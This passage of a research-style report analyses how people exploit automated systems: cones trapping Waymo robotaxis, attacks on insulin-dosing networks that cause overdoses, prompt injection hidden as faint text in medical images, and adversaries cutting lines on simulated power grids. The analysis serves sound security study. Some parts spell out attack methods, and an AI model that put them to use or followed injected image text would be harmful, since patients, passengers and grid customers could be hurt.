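In July 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel began deliberately stopping Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. "All you need is a cone and an empty AV," the group wrote in a post quoted in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023). State regulators were due to decide shortly afterwards whether the companies could run more cars for longer hours. *San Francisco protestors are disabling autonomous vehicles using traffic cones* (Thubron)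 reports that a video explaining the method had almost 5 million views on Twitter.

The cone protest is the incident on real streets most like Kellin Pelrine's games against KataGo. The method needs no expertise, works on two companies' cars, and spreads by video. But it is unclear how the cone affects the car, since it might block a sensor, confuse a learned model or trigger a rule against moving with something on the bonnet. Waymo said that the protesters misunderstood how its cars operate, and called the protest vandalism.

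One of the organisers disagreed, telling reporters that they weren't damaging anyone's property and that the problem was "very fixable". A cone would hardly be a problem for a car with a driver, who would get out and remove it. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, and city officials warned that a disabled car might need a technician to reset it, which could add to congestion.

The cars also caused trouble when nobody was interfering with them. Thubron cites city officials who counted 90 incidents involving Waymo and Cruise vehicles in the first half of 2023. KQED, a local broadcaster, describes dozens of cars clogging a cul-de-sac, and quotes an organiser who said the group didn't really need cones to show how vulnerable the cars were. For forced stops, at least, this seems to support the intermediate view that adversaries and ordinary traffic expose many of the same faults.

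### What counts as exploitation

Most of the hostile things people have done to robotaxis provide no evidence about whether the software can be exploited. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed the windscreens of Waymo cars and set some of them on fire, according to Fortune (2025), but these acts would have damaged a car with a human driver just as much. A useful test for exploitation is whether the same act would have had much less effect on a car with a competent human driver.

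It is harder to say whether a crowd that blocks a driverless car is exploiting how it behaves. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb* (Wang, 2025) reports that a large group surrounded an empty Waymo in the Marina District at about 2 a.m. and that several men climbed on top of it. At one point, three Waymos had stalled. Police eventually cleared a path. A human driver could not safely have driven through the crowd either, so stopping was sensible. However, a person might have reversed away earlier, and the crowd might have been less willing to climb on an occupied car. Selika Josiah Talbott, a transport policy expert whom Wang interviewed, noticed that the car was slow to move off even after an officer had cleared its way.

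### The man with the cones in Denver

The most persistent known case began in September 2026, when Waymo launched its driverless service in Denver. A man in a Toyota Corolla repeatedly stopped in front of Waymo cars, set out traffic cones to keep them from moving, and threw eggs at them. Several headlines, including Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), put the number of attacks at more than 30. But according to the police report quoted in Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, a Waymo investigator knew of "approximately 30 recorded incidents" involving the same suspect.

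Only part of each attack depended on the car's behaviour. The eggs were ordinary vandalism, and a parked Corolla can hold up any driver. But the cones worked because Waymo's cars treat them as marking areas they must not enter, as Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. According to Jalopnik, the man sometimes drove off and left a car boxed in. A human driver would have moved the cones or driven over them.

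This may not be an exploit in the sense used for Go, because the designers intended the cars to stop for cones. People in Phoenix had already used similar tactics in 2021, according to Jalopnik. But it is repeatable. One man caused two or three incidents a week for nearly three months, with no special knowledge and in front of cameras that recorded his face and car.

At first, a spokesman for the district attorney told the Denver Post, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime ..." and a deputy district attorney called it a civil matter. Waymo disagreed because it had to take the cars out of service for cleaning. Reports of the cost conflict. Jalopnik puts the total at about $2,000, while HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of other coverage, gives about $800 per incident. The summary also quotes a former US attorney for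 Colorado who thought the losses could amount to criminal mischief.

The district attorney's office later said it was collecting evidence of damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. By early December, officials were still deciding whether he had committed a crime, according to Stumpf's later article, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The public argument has mostly been about whether egging a car damages it. If it doesn't, prosecutors still have to decide whether trapping a driverless car is itself an offence, and that question matters more for forced stops in general.

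### Passengers in a car that will not leave

A forced stop is mostly a nuisance when the car is empty. Safe Street Rebel told people to choose empty cars, but not everyone does. In January 2026, according to The Autopian, a man attacked a Waymo carrying San Francisco resident Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He pounded on the windows and shouted that he wanted to kill them for "giving money to a robot". Fulop later said they felt helpless and that the man would probably have broken a window if he had kept hitting the same one.

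The passengers had no driver who could recognise the threat and drive away. A human driver might have edged forward, reversed or mounted the kerb, accepting a small risk of hurting the attacker to protect the passengers. A car that stays still when someone is close to it can't easily do this, so an attacker who knows how it behaves can hold it in place by standing next to it.

In at least one of the Denver attacks, the man egged a Waymo with a passenger inside. The passenger, Jeff Hunley, told the New York Times, as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, that he was "more shocked than scared" and felt safe in the car. He also doubted that the man had noticed him, so an attacker who means to inconvenience a company may trap a person by accident.

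No injuries were reported in either incident, and two incidents are too few to show how often this happens. But they suggest that the physical danger from a forced stop depends mostly on what whoever forced it does next, and that someone could stop a car in the same way to rob or attack a passenger.

### Why the company can't simply make the car bolder

A simple game shows why it is difficult to respond by making the cars less timid. A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of an approaching car can cross or wait, and the car can yield or keep going. In each pair of invented payoffs below, the first number is the pedestrian's and the second is the car's.

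| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Game theorists call this encounter between a pedestrian and a car a game of chicken. Each side does better by going first, but the worst result for both is that neither gives way. Each should therefore yield if the other is definitely going to go, so whichever side can commit first gets to go first. A car designed never to hit anyone has in effect committed to yielding.

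Suppose the pedestrian thinks there is a chance q that the car will keep going. Crossing is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 100 > 0

which means that q must be below about 1%. Human drivers rarely want to run anyone over, but some are distracted or drunk, and a pedestrian can't tell which. That small doubt is enough to make most people wait. With a car known always to yield, q is zero, so crossing is always the better choice. To restore the deterrent, a company would need its cars to keep going more than 1% of the time when someone steps out, and some of those people would be hit.

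The threshold is higher for someone who wants to stop the car for its own sake. If stopping it is worth 10 to them instead of 1, they will step out unless q is above about 9%. Making the car slightly less likely to stop would therefore endanger ordinary pedestrians before it deterred an adversary.

Other drivers play a version of the same game. Wan and colleagues cite reports that Waymo's cars once struggled to pull away from stop signs because human drivers kept taking advantage of them, and that Uber and Volvo also worried about people "bullying" their cars. Volvo responded by leaving its first self-driving cars unmarked. This keeps q, the chance that a car won't yield, above zero because nobody can tell which cars will always yield. It works less well as driverless cars become more common. If human drivers fail to yield 4% of the time and driverless cars always yield, q falls below 1%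 once more than three-quarters of the cars are driverless. It also doesn't work for robotaxis that people can recognize by a company logo and roof sensors.

A penalty for obstruction can also deter people without making the car dangerous. Even if the car always yields, crossing in front of it isn't worthwhile when the expected fine exceeds the benefit. The Denver case suggests that the expected fine may currently be close to zero.

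Cones are a different problem because the person who places them can stand safely aside. The company has to decide how sure a car should be that a cone is fake before driving past it. Suppose hitting a roadworks crew would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and ignoring a genuine cone would always lead to hitting a crew. The car should then stop unless fewer than about one cone in 1,000 is genuine. The true risk is lower because many genuine cones mark only minor hazards such as wet paint, but a car would still need strong evidence that a cone was fake before ignoring it.

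Driverless cars have also made the opposite mistake. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) reports that a Waymo on Highway 101 drove into a marked construction zone. The passenger, Elliot Slade, said that the car "went through the cones and then sped up". This one incident doesn't show whether the car misread the cones or weighed them wrongly, or whether Waymo had made its cars more assertive. But it does show that cars in the same fleet can drive through cones they should stop for as well as stop for cones they should ignore, so making every car more or less cautious would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

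The two studies of Autoware found weaknesses that call for opposite changes. Song and colleagues recommend more conservative default settings because an adversary could exploit Autoware's failure to slow down. Wan and colleagues found that Autoware's conservative margins let an adversary stop it with cardboard boxes. Both can be right because they concern different settings, but a developer who applies either lesson too broadly creates the other weakness.

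Wan and colleagues suggest varying the safety margin with speed. A car that slows to walking pace needs less space on each side, so it could move slowly between two boxes that it should not drive between at 30 mph. This would help with objects at the roadside, but not with a person who stands in front of the car and refuses to move. They left the design for future work because the right margin also depends on the vehicle's size, the road and whatever else is moving nearby.

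## Medical devices and clinical AI

Most medical AI examines scans or signals and leaves the decision to a clinician, so an attack has to get past the clinician as well. A few devices, such as insulin pumps that adjust their own doses, act on the body directly, and an attack on them has to get past whatever limits the engineers built in.

### How many devices act on patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, including 335 in 2025. New versions of a product often get their own entry, so the list covers about 1,195 different devices. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

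*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorts the 1,357 entries on the list in January 2026 by what the AI mainly does.

| Main function | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets images or signals | 780 | 57.5% |
| Gives risk scores, alerts or predictions | 380 | 28.0% |
| Plans, guides or delivers treatment | 104 | 7.7% |
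| Measures or models | 78 | 5.7% |
| Manages workflow | 15 | 1.1% |

The treatment row only loosely indicates how many devices act on patients, because it includes software that plans radiotherapy or sizes an implant. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which 84.1% of FDA-listed devices assessed patients instead of intervening. The paper's own search found 36 AI devices for intensive care in the United States and Europe, 32 of which mainly assess patients. According to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, the surgeon still chooses and carries out every movement with most of the surgical robots the FDA has cleared.

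Automated insulin pumps adjust doses on their own, but mostly without learned controllers. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) report in *GlucOS* that no automated insulin system then in use relied on a deep neural network, because a bad prediction could kill someone. Some used older statistical methods, such as linear regression, or model predictive control, which chooses a dose by predicting its likely effect. A few of a controller's parameters may be estimated from the patient's own data, but this is much more limited than having a network learn the whole dosing rule. The MiniMed 780G pump, for example, updates its estimate of the user's insulin needs every 24 hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

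Research on attacking learned insulin controllers is still mostly about prototypes, but this may change. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) reports that deep-learning glucose forecasts were already in trials with patients.

### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

In type 1 diabetes, the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood. An automated system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a controller that calculates how much insulin the person needs, typically every five minutes, and a pump that delivers it. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, so most systems still rely on the user to announce meals and enter their carbohydrate content.

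The standard calculation for a meal is roughly

dose = C/r + (G − T)/s − I

where C is the carbohydrate entered, r is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, G is the glucose reading, T is the target, s is how far one unit lowers glucose, and I is the insulin still active from earlier doses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 100 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. If the sensor reads 200 when the true level is 100, the formula adds two units, enough to lower an already normal level by 100. A level below 70 counts as hypoglycaemia, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death within hours if it is severe and untreated. Insulin can't be removed once it is in the body, although eating sugar helps. Too little insulin is also dangerous, but it generally takes days to kill.

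### Attacks on learned predictors and dosing networks

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) and *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) describe the same attack on apps that use a neural network to predict glucose. The attacker replaces normal or low readings with values above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or above 180 after a meal, so that the network predicts high glucose and the app recommends too much insulin. The algorithms in real apps are often secret, so the 2025 study tested the attack on a published research model, using a standard diabetes dataset.

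This attacker has to alter the readings on their way to the network, so the false readings are not permitted inputs. The attack is also weak evidence that learned models are especially vulnerable, since a false reading of 180 would also raise the dose calculated by the hand-written formula.

Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, looked for a weakness specific to networks. Their target was a research controller that takes the last 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values, covering three hours, and outputs the next dose. The attacker knows the network's weights and can change its inputs. If F(x) is the dose that the network gives for inputs x, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δx such that

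F(x + Δx) = F(x) + a

where a is the extra insulin wanted, and the changes stay small enough to avoid setting off an alarm. Networks of this type are built from simple pieces, each of which is a straight line or zero, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem exactly. It found about 7,000 successful attacks in less than a second. Success here means a wrong dose from the network, which is a component-level effect.

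As a safeguard, the controller had two more networks that had learned the lowest and highest safe doses. The planned attack gets around them by repeatedly requesting slightly less than the maximum dose. A cap on each dose is therefore weak protection by itself. A hypothetical cap of half a unit every five minutes would still allow six units an hour.

Other experiments assume even more access. *KnowSafe* (2023) changed values inside the controller's software in 17,640 simulations, equivalent to about 25 years of one patient's life, and used the same changes to represent attacks and accidental faults. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a smartphone app overwrote the readings stored on a commercial glucose sensor in a laboratory test rig. An attacker with this much access does not need to find a subtle flaw in a neural network.

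### Limiting the total dose

Venugopalan and colleagues wanted to let people use any predictive model they liked, even a malicious one. Their system, GlucOS, runs a simple controller alongside the network and keeps a running total of how much more insulin the network has delivered over the past three hours. If b is the person's background insulin need per hour, the limit is

Σ (network's dose − simple controller's dose) ≤ 3b

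For someone who needs one unit of insulin an hour, the network can never deliver more than three units beyond that need. The team reasons that the body keeps releasing glucose between meals, which will use up the excess over the next three hours, but accepts that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose in the worst case.

Researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual patients, with a network that gave either its normal doses or ten times as much. The table shows the percentage of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Doctors recommend at least 70%.

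| Controller | Normal doses | Tenfold doses |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 88.4% | 0% |
| Network with the limit | 86.8% | 78.2% |
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% | Not applicable |

Without the limit, the virtual patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia, which would probably have killed real patients. The limit prevented this and barely reduced performance in ordinary use. It works regardless of why the network is wrong, so it covers adversarial inputs as well as bugs.

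The result has limits, though. Time in range doesn't show whether glucose was too high or too low, and low glucose is what kills quickly. A network that constantly overdoses also uses up its three-unit allowance at once, and an adversary who could choose when to overdose might do more harm with the same amount. Most importantly, the simple controller reads the same glucose sensor as the network, and the team assumed that nobody had tampered with it. If somebody had, both controllers would rely on the same false reading.

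GlucOS also stops delivering insulin if glucose falls much faster than the calculations predict. In 90 days of use by one person, the fall exceeded the threshold 9% of the time, though never long enough to make the system hand over to manual control. In the one week the team examined in detail, exercise had caused all the longer episodes. Stopping insulin is the medical equivalent of a forced stop in a car, but the trade-off is better because going without insulin for an hour is usually much safer than getting too much. However, a pump that stops too readily will leave its user with high glucose.

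### Misleading the controller with food

Venugopalan and colleagues mention one attack that uses a permitted input, but they didn't test it. An adversary could serve the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, at a restaurant for example, so that the true glucose readings lead the network to a harmful dose.

There is some evidence that unusual meals can cause insulin-dosing errors. *Full closed loop open-source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two common open-source controllers without announcing meals to them. The pigs needed emergency carbohydrate only after a breakfast of fast-absorbing carbohydrate, and the researchers concluded that both controllers gave too much insulin in response to it. No adversary was involved, and neither controller used a neural network. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*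 found that learned predictors had lower average error than a widely used mathematical simulator, but high uncertainty in safety-critical situations. The researchers looked at exercise, fatty meals and alcohol, all of which another person could encourage.

Still, the restaurant attack seems far-fetched, because someone who can control what a particular person eats has simpler ways to hurt them. The adversary would also have to know which controller the patient uses, how sensitive the patient is to insulin and roughly what their glucose level is, and then get the timing right without a rehearsal.

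### Meals that nobody ate

Patients themselves mislead insulin controllers quite often. Some enter carbohydrate they haven't eaten when the system gives them less insulin than they think they need. A 46-year-old user of an open-source system, quoted in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, said it "reacts a little more aggressively" after she adds a few "fake carbs".

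Some clinicians recommend overstating carbohydrate intake to insulin-dosing software. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement by Italian diabetes specialists, discusses SmartGuard, which reduces a meal dose when it predicts low glucose and doesn't let the user turn this off. The statement suggests entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than planned, depending on the stage of pregnancy and the person's sensitivity to insulin. In a simplified case where the software cuts every meal dose by a fifth, entering 25% more carbohydrate would restore the original dose, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a similar practice with the MiniMed 780G and notes that the manufacturer doesn't recommend it.

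The trick of entering false carbohydrate data does not transfer fully to Control-IQ, a rival system. The Italian statement advises against relying on it there, although *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* describes two Control-IQ users who still needed either false carbohydrate entries or manual override doses.

Entering a false meal has the same structure as an exploit, although it would be odd to call these patients adversaries, because they want the treatment to work and may well be right to override the controller. The designers assumed that announced meals were real, the controller cannot immediately check, and a false entry reliably gets round a safety feature. The method requires no skill and works on conventional software.

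Limits on automatic insulin corrections don't prevent an overdose from a false meal entry. The MiniMed 780G limits its automatic corrections to 8% of the total daily dose in any 45 minutes, which is 4 units for someone who uses 50 a day. But a false entry of 60 grams of carbohydrate, at one unit per 10 grams, calls for a meal dose of 6 units at once. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that these systems can't make up for an excessive dose given for overestimated carbohydrate. They can withhold further insulin, but the insulin already given may still cause most of the harm.

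One manufacturer lets users ask for more insulin directly, so they don't have to enter a false meal to get it. Users in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* had a "Boost" button that makes the controller more aggressive and an "Ease-Off" button that makes it less so. The controller records Boost as a request for more insulin, so its later predictions don't include glucose from a meal the user never ate.

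A malicious person could also enter false meals, but would need the patient's phone or pump, and could then often order a dose directly. This need for access makes a relative or carer a more realistic adversary than a stranger. It also limits the scale of an attack, because feeding false meals to thousands of pumps would mean breaking into them, whereas a driver can try the same manoeuvre on every robotaxi that passes.

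### Who gains from a misread scan

Few outsiders would profit from giving a stranger the wrong diagnosis, but a clinic might profit from fooling a model that an insurer uses to check whether a scan justifies the treatment billed. The clinic supplies the scan, so it could commit billing fraud by turning the image into an adversarial example before sending it, without breaking into anything.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) confirms that healthcare organisations use AI for clinical, financial and administrative purposes, and that the FDA regulates only some of these uses. The FDA's list therefore doesn't measure how exposed insurers are.

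The incentive is easy to write down. If an altered scan raises the chance of payment by d, the payment is B, the chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is F, then cheating pays when

dB > pF

In an example with invented figures, cheating that raises the chance of a $1,000 payment by 30 percentage points is worth an average of $300 per claim. If the penalty is $50,000, cheating pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 0.6% per claim. A clinic can cheat on thousands of claims, but each one gives an auditor another chance to notice.

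Falsifying the written record would be easier, as Raff and colleagues argued, but an altered scan is easier to deny. An auditor who finds a false diagnosis in the notes will ask who wrote it, but if the model flags a scan that looks normal to a radiologist, the auditor may blame a software error. Unlike most attacks on medical AI, this one has both a plausible motive and an opportunity, but that isn't evidence that anyone has tried it. The patient may also be harmed if the false finding stays in their record and a later doctor relies on it.

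### Text hidden in medical images

As the experiments with roadside signs showed, vision-language models may follow instructions written in a picture. This is called prompt injection.

In medicine, an attacker could place instructions in an image as text small or faint enough for a doctor to miss. Scans often carry labels and measurements that the model needs, so telling it to ignore all writing is not an easy fix. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in cancer imaging. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the earlier paper, moves from diagnosis to surgery.

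For now, this threat is mostly outside the regulated market. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Clinicians can still show scans to a general-purpose chatbot, but device counts don't include this use.

A patient who uploads a photograph, or a clinic that submits a scan, can put anything in the image, including hidden text, without unauthorized access. Changing an image already in a hospital's archive would normally require a break-in or an insider.

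### What clinicians catch

The usual safeguard for advisory AI is a doctor who checks its output. How much safety this adds depends on the share of the model's errors the doctor catches. If the doctor catches 90%, only a tenth of the errors get through. For most devices, the public documents don't report this share. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reviewed the submission summaries for 717 radiology devices. Only 56 (8%) reported testing with a human in the loop, and 33 (5%) reported prospective testing, which follows new cases as they arrive instead of using old ones.

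Even a well-measured value of c for ordinary errors might not apply to an attack. A doctor may catch mistakes because they look silly, and an adversary can avoid the silly ones. Freyer and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and fatigue from too many alarms among the problems with AI in intensive care.

A doctor's ability to catch an AI error also depends on what else they can see. A radiologist who looks at the original scan can disagree with a model that has missed a fracture, but this is harder if the AI is inside the scanner and helped to produce the image. Alshahrani counts 399 authorisations, about a quarter of the total, for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, and notes that users may be less aware of AI there than in separate software. Predictions are even harder to check, because a doctor can't tell by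 looking at a patient whether a 70% risk of collapse should have been 20%. Of the 36 intensive-care devices that Freyer and colleagues found, 13 make predictions.

A clinician's review sometimes comes too late to prevent harm from an attack. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, explain that AI may sort cases before a clinician sees them, or interpret images with no clinician involved. Triage tools make up 11.4% of FDA-listed devices in the analysis that Freyer and colleagues cite. If an attack makes an urgent scan look routine, the radiologist may read it correctly but several hours too late.

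The best measurement of a human safeguard in this area comes from Venugopalan and colleagues, who gave six students with diabetes an alert that warned them up to 15 minutes before their glucose was likely to fall too low. Over two months, the average share of time they spent in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, even though all six already had standard alarms. The study was a small before-and-after comparison and did not test an attack. The alert works by extending the last 20 minutes of sensor readings in a straight line, so it should help when the controller gives too much insulin. If somebody has falsified the readings, the alert will not go off, and a patient who has to approve each dose will see the same false readings.

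## Power grids, traffic signals and industrial plants

Infrastructure is harder to reach through permitted inputs than cars are, because few people can supply inputs to a model in a power company's control room, while anyone can pull in front of a robotaxi. However, a successful attack on infrastructure could affect many more people at once.

### Where models forecast, advise and control

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describe the main uses of AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts these uses by how close they are to that equipment.

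| Level | Example uses of AI | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models | None in control |
| Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state | Some direct control |
| Supervision of a process or site | Early warnings of faults, maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators | Advice |
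| Business networks | Language models and AI agents that help plan work | Planning |

The list mixes established and potential uses and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how many plants let a model act without approval. The agencies advise operators to limit this autonomy, because problems can escalate before anyone notices, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

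Power companies also rely on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine to decide which power stations to run. For minute-by-minute decisions, researchers mostly propose AI as an adviser. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a system that recommends an action to a human dispatcher, who can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for a better one. Most experiments on attacking grid controllers leave the dispatcher out and let the model act alone in a simulator.

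### Cutting lines on a simulated grid

When a power line goes out of service, the electricity it carried shifts to other lines almost at once. If lines A and B carry flows f_A and f_B, and a share L of B's flow moves to A, then A carries

f_A + L × f_B

Suppose line A carries 80 megawatts and has a limit of 100, and line B carries 60. If half of B's flow moves to A when B fails, A has to carry 110 megawatts. If A then disconnects too, its flow moves to other lines, and the failure can spread into a blackout.

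Grid operators follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to keep working normally after the loss of any single line or power station. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), who work for France's transmission grid operator, RTE, explain in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* why the rule is getting harder to meet. They write that ageing grids are operating closer to their limits, and that operators don't have time to simulate every possible failure at the finer time steps they now need.

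RTE built a grid simulator, and researchers have used it for a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". The player, usually a learned controller, can switch lines, rearrange connections at substations and change the output of power stations. One of the 2020 competitions had a robustness track with an opponent that disconnected one line for four hours each day. The opponent chose the line at random from a set of ten, favouring those carrying an unusually heavy load.

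Omnes and colleagues ran four leading entries with and without this opponent. Scores could range from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100, and doing nothing scored 0. The three entries from the competition with the opponent lost between 10 and 29 points when it was active. The fourth, from a competition without one, lost 39 points, falling from 58 to 19. This suggests that practice against an opponent helps, but one entry isn't enough to establish it.

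The opponent followed a fixed rule and did not target a particular controller's weaknesses. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to exploit those weaknesses. As in the Go experiments, they froze the controller and rewarded the adversary for making it perform badly. The adversary could disconnect a line about every four hours, chosen from roughly a sixth of the lines. The researchers had excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

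The table shows how long the simulated grid ran before a blackout, out of a maximum of 72 hours. KAIST and PARL are agents that won two of the 2020 competitions.

| Controller and grid | No attack | Random line cuts | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, small grid | 68 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |
| KAIST, larger grid | 62 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| PARL, larger grid | 72 hours | 9 hours | 35 minutes |

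Random line cuts caused most of the damage to KAIST on the larger grid, so its main problem was coping badly with the loss of almost any line. PARL's result is closer to the Go result, because the trained adversary harmed it far more than random cuts did.

The attack transferred much better than the cyclic attack did between Go programs. An adversary trained against KAIST reduced the running time of a third controller, NANYANG, from 38 hours to 8. Pan and colleagues think the adversary had learned which lines matter most to the grid, not just a quirk of one controller. If so, it might also defeat a hand-written controller, and the result would be weaker evidence that learned controllers are especially vulnerable.

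Better average performance again did not mean better worst-case performance. In the transfer tests, KAIST ran for 66 hours without an attack and NANYANG ran for 38. Against the same adversary, KAIST lasted only 1.5 hours and NANYANG lasted 8.

Pan and colleagues then retrained KAIST with the adversary present. It survived the adversary for 28 hours on average instead of 4, and completed all 72 hours when nobody attacked. The improvement without an attack supports the intermediate view that an adversary can also expose ordinary faults. Training against random cuts instead left KAIST slightly more vulnerable to the trained adversary, which caused a blackout after two hours. Even the controller retrained with the adversary still failed well before the end when attacked, and the researchers left repeated rounds of attack and retraining for future work. In Go, new adversaries defeated each defence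 that researchers tried.

Operators who follow the N-1 rule keep enough spare capacity to lose any one line, so these blackouts don't show that cutting one line would black out a real grid. These controllers had let the simulated grid drift into states where a single cut caused a blackout. A harder test is to cut several lines at once, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, a 2026 paper, uses a benchmark in which the opponent can cut up to three, one in each area of the grid.

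A fixed opponent can itself have a weakness. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, noticed that the opponent in the 2026 competition cancelled an attack on a region if any of its target lines there was already disconnected. Their controller therefore keeps one such line switched off in each region when the grid can run without it. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, using simulation and optimisation instead of a learned decision rule. This tactic wouldn't work against a saboteur who didn't follow the competition's rules.

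### False measurements and false forecasts

An attacker can also falsify the readings a controller receives instead of tampering with the grid itself. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), altered readings made a trained agent choose unsafe settings for a generator and a battery, which overloaded a line for more than 8 hours in a 24-hour test. Tjhay and colleagues built adversaries that change readings by at most 10%, because earlier work suggested that grid operators' standard consistency checks can't detect changes of that size. A dispatcher who sees the same false readings may have no reason to reject the model's advice. But to alter the readings, the attacker has to break in somewhere between the sensors and the model.

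Forecasting models take some inputs from outside the power company. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reviews successful attacks on forecasts of demand, solar power and wind power, and notes that wind forecasts are especially vulnerable in high winds. It also cites an attack that significantly raised operating costs by targeting forecasts of inertia, the grid's natural resistance to sudden changes in frequency.

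An attack can increase forecast errors and costs without causing anyone to lose power. In an invented example, an attacker makes a company forecast demand of 9,500 megawatts when the true figure will be 10,000. The company schedules 9,500 megawatts of generation and keeps another 800 in reserve. When demand rises above the forecast, the reserve supplies the missing 500. Customers notice nothing, though the company may pay more for electricity.

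Only 300 megawatts of reserve are now left. If a 700-megawatt power station then fails, the grid is 400 megawatts short, and operators may have to disconnect about 4% of demand. More generally,

shortfall = forecast error + lost generation − reserve − extra supply that operators can find in time

and customers lose power only if the result is above zero. Operators would normally see demand running ahead of the forecast and start looking for extra supply before anything else went wrong. If they found 400 megawatts, nobody would be cut off. The attacker controls only the forecast error, so the attack needs bad luck or a second attack to succeed.

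The margin is smaller after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers a few at a time. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines an attacker who alters public inputs such as weather data and can query the forecasting model, but doesn't know how it works. If the false forecast is too low, operators may plan to reconnect more customers than the network can supply, and the restoration fails. Here a wrong forecast leaves people without power more directly, but the attack requires that a blackout has already happened.

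Anyone can read a weather service's public data, but changing what reaches the power company means tampering with the service or the connection, so the data isn't a permitted input. An exception would be a forecaster who accepts readings from amateur weather stations, since anyone could submit false ones.

### One car's false data at a junction

Traffic signals offer a useful comparison because researchers have attacked a signal system that did not use machine learning. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, an experimental system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars with a special radio broadcast their speed and position, and I-SIG uses this to decide how long each light stays green. In road tests in Arizona and California, it reduced total delay by 26.6%.

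The attacker altered the radio unit in one car to send a false speed and position. I-SIG accepted the messages because they carried a valid certificate, which confirms who sent a message but not whether it is true. In simulations, this one car increased total delay by as much as 68.1%. I-SIG had cut delay to 73.4% of its former level, so the attack raised it to up to about 23% more than without the system (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.23).

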